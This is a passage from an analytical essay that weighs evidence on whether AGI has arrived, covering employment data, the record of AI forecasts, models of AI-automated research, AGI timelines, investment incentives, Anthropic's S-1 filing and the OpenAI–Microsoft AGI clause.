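Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. Fortune (2026) lists other explanations, including high interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies and remote work. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening well after rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.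 Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the pattern descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

Other researchers disagree about whether young people's job prospects have worsened at all. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites similar effects on hiring in the US and the UK. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey and found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment also didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

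Both findings could be correct. Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates as a whole, which can hide a decline in a few occupations. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. A rise that isn't statistically significant may also still be real if the survey is too small to detect it.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon's survey of 1,250 Americans that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people. More importantly, rejected applicants can't know whether they would have been hired if AI didn't exist. The survey is good evidence against mass dismissals, but it could easily miss the decline in hiring that Brynjolfsson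 and colleagues found.

### What a slow economy can show

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), three prominent critics of AI hype, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how soon it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, yet clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. Unlike many people, they therefore do not take the lack of a large economic effect as evidence that AI's abilities are overstated.

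They oppose both the idea that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles away and the idea that society should protect existing institutions from change. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay gives electricity and the internet as examples of "normal" technologies, so the word allows for enormous effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who came to agree with the essay because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood its thesis.

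Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Reviewers reject a lot of human research too, but "unambiguously" suggests that these papers fell far short.

There is good evidence of a wide gap between AI systems' test scores and their performance on real work, but less evidence that the gap is growing. Models have reached the maximum score on several tests with checkable answers, while Fable 5 completed fewer than a sixth of the freelance projects. But that share, as judged by human reviewers rather than a program, had risen sixfold in under a year. If the rise continues, the gap on this kind of work will narrow, because scores on those tests can't go any higher.

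Slow adoption of AI may be weak evidence against claims of AGI, because it can have causes other than limited capability. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, writes from a consultant's experience that capability is now rarely what holds organisations back, whereas approval chains, procurement rules and professional norms do. If so, the economy would look much the same for some time whether or not AGI had arrived.

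The absence of a large economic effect is stronger evidence against AGI the longer AGI would have had to produce one. As an invented example, suppose the chance of seeing no large effect on total employment or output by December 2026 would be 95% if AGI had arrived that September and 99% if it had not. Seeing no effect would then raise the odds against arrival by a factor of only 1.04 (0.99 divided by 0.95). If there were still no large effect ten years later, the corresponding chances might be 20% and 80%, and the factor would be four.

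Conversely, a collapse in hiring would not prove that AGI had arrived, since a narrow system that was very good at bookkeeping could put many bookkeepers out of work. Today's employment figures reflect decisions that employers made about older models, so they are almost irrelevant to claims that AGI is near.

But slow adoption would be harder to explain for AGI than it was for electricity. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, whereas a system that met the charter's definition could join a company much as a new employee does, reading the same documents and using the same software. Employers would still have to worry about trust and legal liability, but they would have less to reorganise. The longer a supposed AGI was on sale without replacing many people, the more reason there would be to doubt that it met the definition.

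Slow adoption also cannot explain failures in direct tests, such as Fable 5's unacceptable ring design. It is a weak explanation at OpenAI too, which has its own models, expert users and a strong incentive to automate its research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of a person's. That is extremely fast adoption, though the figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI concluded that "humans are still central to AI development".

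## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that most forecasters had predicted too little progress. If claims of rapid progress were mostly hype, forecasts that took them seriously should have predicted too much. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had done better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic.

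Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
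| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on economic output and employment by now | No (Todd and most others) | No |

Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most of the panel. He blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought of scores as rising by a steady number of percentage points, whereas a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

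Todd was grading his own forecasts, and his verdict supports the argument he made in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he gives the raw numbers, which anyone can check. A bigger problem is that most of the questions concern benchmarks in mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest. On output and jobs, which are closer to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, the forecasters who expected little change were right.

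Progress can also be faster than cautious forecasters predicted but slower than enthusiasts predicted. The enthusiasts' claims may therefore be hype even if the average forecaster underestimated progress.

### Forecasts for 2025 did better

Other forecasters did well on the benchmarks that Todd's panel got wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On the computer-use test OSWorld, respondents expected 60%, and the best model reached 72.6%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

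Todd's August 2025 forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was lower than the 40% these people had expected a year earlier. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress is therefore too strong, at least for 2025.

How good a forecast looks also depends on when it is scored. The boldest forecasters would have looked foolish in August 2025, while the cautious ones look foolish in autumn 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, published that August, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the very fast progress he had thought possible in 2025 had not happened. He had thought models might have reached a time horizon of eight hours by then. Instead, horizons were doubling every 135 days or so, about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

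Earlier forecasts also erred in different directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts of 32 milestones in a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers against what had happened by 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. But the AI blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. Its superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the philosopher Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). AI reached that standard in July 2025. This miss alone could have been bad luck, since about one in 43 events correctly given a 2.3% chance should happen. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters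 Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that superforecasters and subject experts also underestimated progress on three other AI tests, which makes bad luck less likely. Expertise didn't help much, as the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, across all subjects, that had been settled by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

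### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest miss in Todd's review comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

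The 2054 figure deserves less weight than the survey's size suggests. In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Those tasks include mathematics, so a later date for one mathematics problem makes little sense unless opinions changed a lot in a year. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the rounds are very similar in design.

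The wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date became 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analysis also adds uncertainty. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts must use judgement to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves.

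LEAP's experts did better on a similar question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that implies about 7% by September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. On the same assumption, those figures imply roughly 12% and 3% by September 2026. The early solution was therefore about four times as likely under the 81% forecast as under the 30% forecast, which is useful evidence for the optimists but much less dramatic than a miss of 28 years.

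### How "AI 2027" has done so far

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and another author, Scott Alexander, debated scale with Marcus in 2022. A scenario like this is a fairer test of the enthusiasts' forecasts than a survey average.

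In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised the figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, events that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in about mid-2029.

The scenario's specific predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model had reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

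This is also self-grading, and the grade depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises it from 65% to 75%. Coding time horizons were slightly ahead of the schedule set by the model behind the scenario, but they grew at only 66% of the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error. Even the more favorable figures mostly show that the scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, though the gap was much smaller than readers who dismissed it as science fiction would have expected.

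### What company leaders predicted

Todd found that things company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. He calls this only a little too optimistic, which is fair for a short forecast because the delay is a year at most. But if the same ratio held for longer forecasts, AGI predicted in three years would arrive in three to nine years.

Some of the most prominent predictions failed outright:

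- **Elon Musk, April 2024:** he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, offered to bet against him, and another businessman offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The end of 2025 passed without such a system.
- **Sam Altman, January 2025:** he wrote that agents might that year "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies". Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gave this four marks out of ten, because companies did use agents but few had changed much.
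- **Dario Amodei, March 2025:** Anthropic's chief executive expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Even at Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI was only a little over 80% in May 2026.

Altman's prediction is hard to call wrong because he said "may". Amodei was right about the direction, and his own company came close to the figure 14 months later, which fits Todd's rule. Musk's prediction was further off, since AI still can't do many things that ordinary people can.

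AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts all three as misses. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and found only one correct, the Olympiad gold medal. The fourth miss was from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Five forecasts is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions. But those are the ones most people hear, so leaders can be only slightly too optimistic on average and still leave the public expecting far too much.

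Company leaders have overestimated their own businesses too. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below its earlier projections. Outside forecasters, however, underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The journalist Kevin Roose made a safer prediction, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Brockman's "we're there" comes close to fulfilling it, whether or not his claim is true.

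### The sceptics' forecasts

It is too early to judge Greene's guess, in Undark, that AGI would arrive in the early to mid 2100s. The guess was less eccentric than it now sounds, since the researchers who forecast full automation gave a date in the same range, 2116. Greene also expected AGI to need an entirely new approach to machine learning, which is still an open question.

Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of the 475 respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging a method, so rapid progress alone doesn't prove them wrong. The survey does show that confidence in the method was a minority view among researchers, which executives left out when they presented it as settled.

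Marcus has made forecasts that are easier to check. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great advances in mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus was wrong, and he had sounded as confident as the executives he criticises.

His most carefully written forecast is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, they list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks are:

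- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh
- answering subtle questions about a new novel
- writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- writing Pulitzer-quality books
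- writing Oscar-quality screenplays
- making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries
- turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

AI has to write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human help. The bet excludes physical tasks, and a panel of judges will decide the outcome.

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would require about an 89% chance of success on each. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

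The bet has another year to run. Recent results, notably GPT-6 Astra's play in unfamiliar games and the machine-checked Riemann proof, bring some tasks within reach. But Marcus wins if AI fails at three of the ten tasks. If the judges find the books and screenplays short of prize-winning quality, one more failure would win him the bet. Both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Hardly any human could do eight of them either, so failure would be much weaker evidence against it.

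Overconfidence affects both camps. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people to answer questions about AI's future with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the correct answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever the outcome.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

Past forecasts extrapolated from progress made mostly by human researchers. A newer argument for AGI soon is that AI will take over the research and make progress much faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in detail. Its co-authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

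The argument starts from Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to automate most such work within a few years, and possibly all of it. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's later figures point to a similar date. In November 2026, AI could complete tasks that take people 27 hours about half the time. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 1,100 hours by mid-2028, or between six and seven months of full-time work. But AI would still fail about half the tasks of that length, even though METR's tasks are unusually tidy.

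Once AI can do research, a company can run many AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a model uses about 500,000 to do a researcher's daily work. That would be enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, with an error of perhaps a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

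Better software would then make the automated researchers more numerous or more able, and they would improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. The model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}, \qquad E = kA \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, $E$ is the amount of research labour, and $k$ and $c$ are constants. Once AI does all the work, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. A larger $\lambda$ means that extra labour helps more, and a larger $\beta$ means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Progress accelerates if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less.

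Historical data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives $\lambda$ = 1.40 and $\beta$ = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for $r$ extends below 1, in one case to 0.73. If $r$ were 0.73 and $\beta$ stayed the same, each doubling would take 21% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take about eight years. The data also come from a period when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

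Limited computing power might be the main obstacle. The experiments researchers need to test their ideas may have to grow along with the largest models. If so, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. Long training runs and any tasks that AI can't take over could also slow progress, though Chan and colleagues say there is little data on either.

Six researchers responded in November in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026). They object that the paper they are answering gives no precise route to AGI, and that nobody else can give one either. They say progress might depend on a discovery in cognitive science that nobody has made. They also ask why machines built by people would know how to build a machine more intelligent than people, if people don't know how themselves. They conclude that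 talk of AGI soon is "pure speculation".

Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that the model leaves out the route to AGI. It treats software quality as one number that keeps rising, so it can't show whether the rise leads to every human ability or only to much better programming and mathematics. But they treat not knowing the route as a reason to be confident that AGI is far away, when it is a reason to be uncertain. In 2024, nobody could have laid out the steps to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either. That proof also partly answers their question, since Claude contributed a crucial idea that mathematicians had lacked. They also say Chan and colleagues predicted that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, but Chan and colleagues wrote only that full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously".

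### When forecasters now expect AGI

Kokotajlo's changes of mind have become a news story in their own right. Voss wrote in October 2026 that he had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. His own group's posts give a different history:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| February 2026 | AI does all coding | Median 2029 |
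| April 2026 | AI does all coding | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |

In 2025, 2027 was the most likely single year, but a later date could still have been more likely than not. In February 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after full coding automation, or around 2030. The figure of 2034 may refer to another milestone. By the time Voss reported it, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved the forecast dates earlier because coding agents were improving faster than expected, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved them slightly earlier again.

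The November change was larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

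It rests heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or the measurement is too high, and Lifland and colleagues mostly assume the model was wrong. They also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

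Other forecasters expect AGI much later:

| Forecasters | What AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Outperform 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
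| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The LEAP dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 50% to 40%, and the year by which AGI is as likely as not moves into the 2050s. The panel was also forecasting when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

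Definitions can't explain a gap of more than 20 years, because the group with the earliest date uses a stricter definition than LEAP, requiring AI to match the best experts. Timing may explain some of the gap, since LEAP's experts answered in April and May, before the mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. They had also just been too cautious about a much shorter-term question. Their median forecast for the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

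That is a good reason to move their AGI date forward, but not necessarily to 2027. They correctly expected little economic change by now, and their definition of AGI requires it to do nearly every kind of office work. The 2027 forecast will also be hard for outsiders to score, because only a company's own staff can tell whether the company could do without its human researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how much of their research AI does.

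## Whether AGI claims serve investment

Much of the evidence that AGI is near comes from companies that want people to invest in them. Anthropic's rate of progress led some forecasters to expect fully automated AI research in 2027, and outsiders have few ways of checking that rate. The company also sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Critics had argued for years that the industry's need for money explains what it says about AGI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

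1. AI companies need more capital than they earn.
2. Investors pay more for a company if they expect it to build AGI.
3. The people who announce AGI own part of such a company or raise money for it.
4. So the need for money shapes their announcements.
5. So nobody should believe the announcements.

Accounts and contracts can show how much money the companies need, what investors pay and who owns the shares. Showing that anyone would have spoken differently without the money is much harder. Even if they would have, that would not mean everyone should dismiss their claims, because people can profit from saying something true.

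### What the critics object to

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make the broadest version of the argument in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They think the term also helps executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private investment and public spending. They begin with Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said AGI was "coming very, very soon" at Donald Trump's January 2025 press conference for Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure investment programme.

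Hanna and Bender are as worried about politics as about finance. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said that AGI would solve climate change and that people shouldn't worry about AI's own emissions. They also think the promise of AGI helped persuade the US House of Representatives to pass a bill containing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate later removed.

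These examples show that AGI is a useful idea for people who want money or light regulation. They give much weaker support to the claim that the term "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". Hanna and Bender base that claim mostly on the lack of an agreed definition, but a vague term can still have clear cases. Some men plainly have beards, even though people disagree about how many hairs make one. Hanna and Bender also described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. That description was already narrow in 2025, and it poorly describes models that now prove theorems and control robots.

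In *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model*, the AI and robotics researcher Emmanuel Kahembwe complained in 2022 that excitement over systems like Gato hurt other research. He said many interesting topics are "underfunded" because big technology companies and most of their researchers aren't interested in them. Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds charitable AI projects, adds that talk of AGI distracts people from problems they could use AI to address now.

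Kahembwe could be right even if AGI were close, since a researcher working on larger models isn't working on something else. But his complaint holds only if the neglected topics would have received the money instead. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, might have spent it on advertising software or returned it to shareholders.

Gato is also a poor example of the investment argument because DeepMind had a rich owner, Alphabet, and did not need to sell shares to pay for a bigger Gato. De Freitas may have wanted more of Alphabet's computers for his research, hoped to attract new colleagues, or just been excited, but these are guesses.

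Marcus doubts that AI companies' profits can justify the money invested in them. This claim can be checked against the companies' accounts, unlike the claim that AGI is a myth.

### How much money the companies need

Anthropic gave the first detailed look at its finances on 26 October 2026, in an S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports these figures:

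| January to June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Cash from operations | −$1.5 billion | +$3.9 billion |

Anthropic also recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest six-month losses any company has ever reported. Anthropic had borrowed by issuing notes that convert into shares, and $72.4 billion of the loss is an accounting charge for the rise in the notes' value. The company did not spend that money, so the net loss overstates how fast it uses up cash.

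Anthropic made a profit of $1.6 billion by its own adjusted measure, which excludes the shares it gives to employees. Those shares are a real cost to the other shareholders because they reduce each one's stake in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that sales reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but the adjusted profit margin fell to 11%, from 19% in the second. Marcus can still say that profits are elusive because the company made an operating loss, but that argument was much stronger when sales were a thirteenth as large.

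Anthropic no longer needs investors to pay its daily bills. It has raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it in October, by Mowshowitz's account. It needs capital because it has promised to buy about $800 billion of computing power. At the third quarter's rate, that is about 12 years of sales:

$$\frac{\$800\text{ billion}}{4 \times \$16.8\text{ billion}} \approx 11.9$$

The cash Anthropic held in October and all the proceeds of the November share sale would cover only about a quarter of these commitments, so the company has to keep growing fast or raise much more money.

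OpenAI has relied on investors for longer. They have put more than $180 billion into it, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the company once expected its first annual profit in 2029. Its payments to a single supplier, Microsoft, indicate the scale of its costs. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, cites Microsoft's annual report, which records $24.1 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. OpenAI owed Microsoft another $6 billion at the end of that period. Halfway through that year, OpenAI's own annualized sales were only about $20 billion.

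The critics are right that the leading companies need far more capital than they earn. But a company that was about to build AGI would also have good reason to borrow heavily and buy computers. Heavy spending shows that executives are confident or want to seem so, and doesn't show whether they are correct.

### What investors are paying for

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI. The company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The most aggressive AGI forecasts also depend on automated AI research, so Anthropic was asking shareholders to fund something very close to the path to AGI, whatever it was called.

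But investors could pay a high price without believing in AGI. Before the listing, press reports put Anthropic's target value at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, or 22 to 30 times its annual sales at the third quarter's rate. Suppose that investors will eventually pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, and that Anthropic will keep 30% of its sales as profit. (Both numbers are invented.) To be worth $1.75 trillion, it would need annual sales of

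$$\frac{\$1{,}750\text{ billion}}{25 \times 0.30} \approx \$233\text{ billion},$$

which is about three and a half times the third quarter's rate. Sales grew by 45% in that quarter alone. If they kept growing that fast, Anthropic would reach $233 billion in less than a year, and at 5% a quarter it would take a little over six years. Investors would want somewhat more growth than this to reward them for waiting. Still, someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away could buy the shares because programmers like Claude.

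The market's reaction to the listing is just as hard to interpret. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the offer price, even though US share indexes had hit seven-month lows. The rise shows strong demand, but new shares often rise on their first day because banks price them cautiously. The rise also means that the sellers received about $14 billion less than the shares were worth that evening, a poor result if they were using talk of AGI to get the highest possible price.

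A researcher would need an AGI claim made without other news to measure what it is worth to investors. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while presenting Astra, so a rise in the shares of OpenAI's backers could have been a response to the model's test scores. OpenAI's own shares weren't publicly traded. Investors very plausibly pay extra for the prospect of AGI, and Son and others evidently thought it would help them raise money, but nobody can work out the size of that premium from a share price.

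### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For about seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave AGI direct financial consequences. Microsoft began investing in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by 2025. In return it received rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology, but it would lose its commercial rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' announcements and press reports.

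| Terms | How the companies would decide that AGI existed | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The contract's test was not public; OpenAI's charter had a definition | Commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion | Commercial rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Exclusive rights, OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
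| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The only public indication of where "pre-AGI" ended was the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is far too loose for a contract worth billions. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI.

The profit test of 2023, which a press report revealed in December 2024, was much more precise but had little to do with intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from one very popular narrow product. It could also build a machine that matched people at everything and earn much less, because competitors had done the same and driven down the price. The test also depended on the *ability* to generate the profit, so somebody would still have had to forecast it.

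Microsoft (2025) announced the expert panel when OpenAI restructured that October. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, which it valued at $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI could have stopped sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified AGI. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it hadn't changed.

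Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but other companies can now have one too. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, which fits Brockman's remark in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract.

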